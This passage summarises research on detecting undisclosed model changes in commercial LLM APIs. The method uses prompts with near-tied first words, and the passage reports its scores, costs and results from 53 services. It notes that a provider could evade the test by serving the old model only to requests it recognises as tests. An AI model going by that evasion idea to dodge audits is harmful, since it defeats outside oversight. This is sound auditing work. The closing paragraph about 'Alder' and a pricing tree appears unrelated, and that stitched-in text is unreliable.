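Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only the words in the answer. It finds prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the model can make one clearly more likely. With five such prompts, the method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, while the best other word-only method scored 0.88 and cost $67.

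Daily checks of 53 commercial services over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public records confirmed that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one. The test can't distinguish such a replacement from a harmless software update, and it would miss a change if the provider kept using the old model for requests it recognised as tests.

These methods work well partly because training a language model usually changes most of its parameters, which can affect the answer to almost any prompt. But if Alder changes one branch of a tree, only the drivers who reach that branch get a new price, so an outsider who checked a sample of quotes could easily miss the change.
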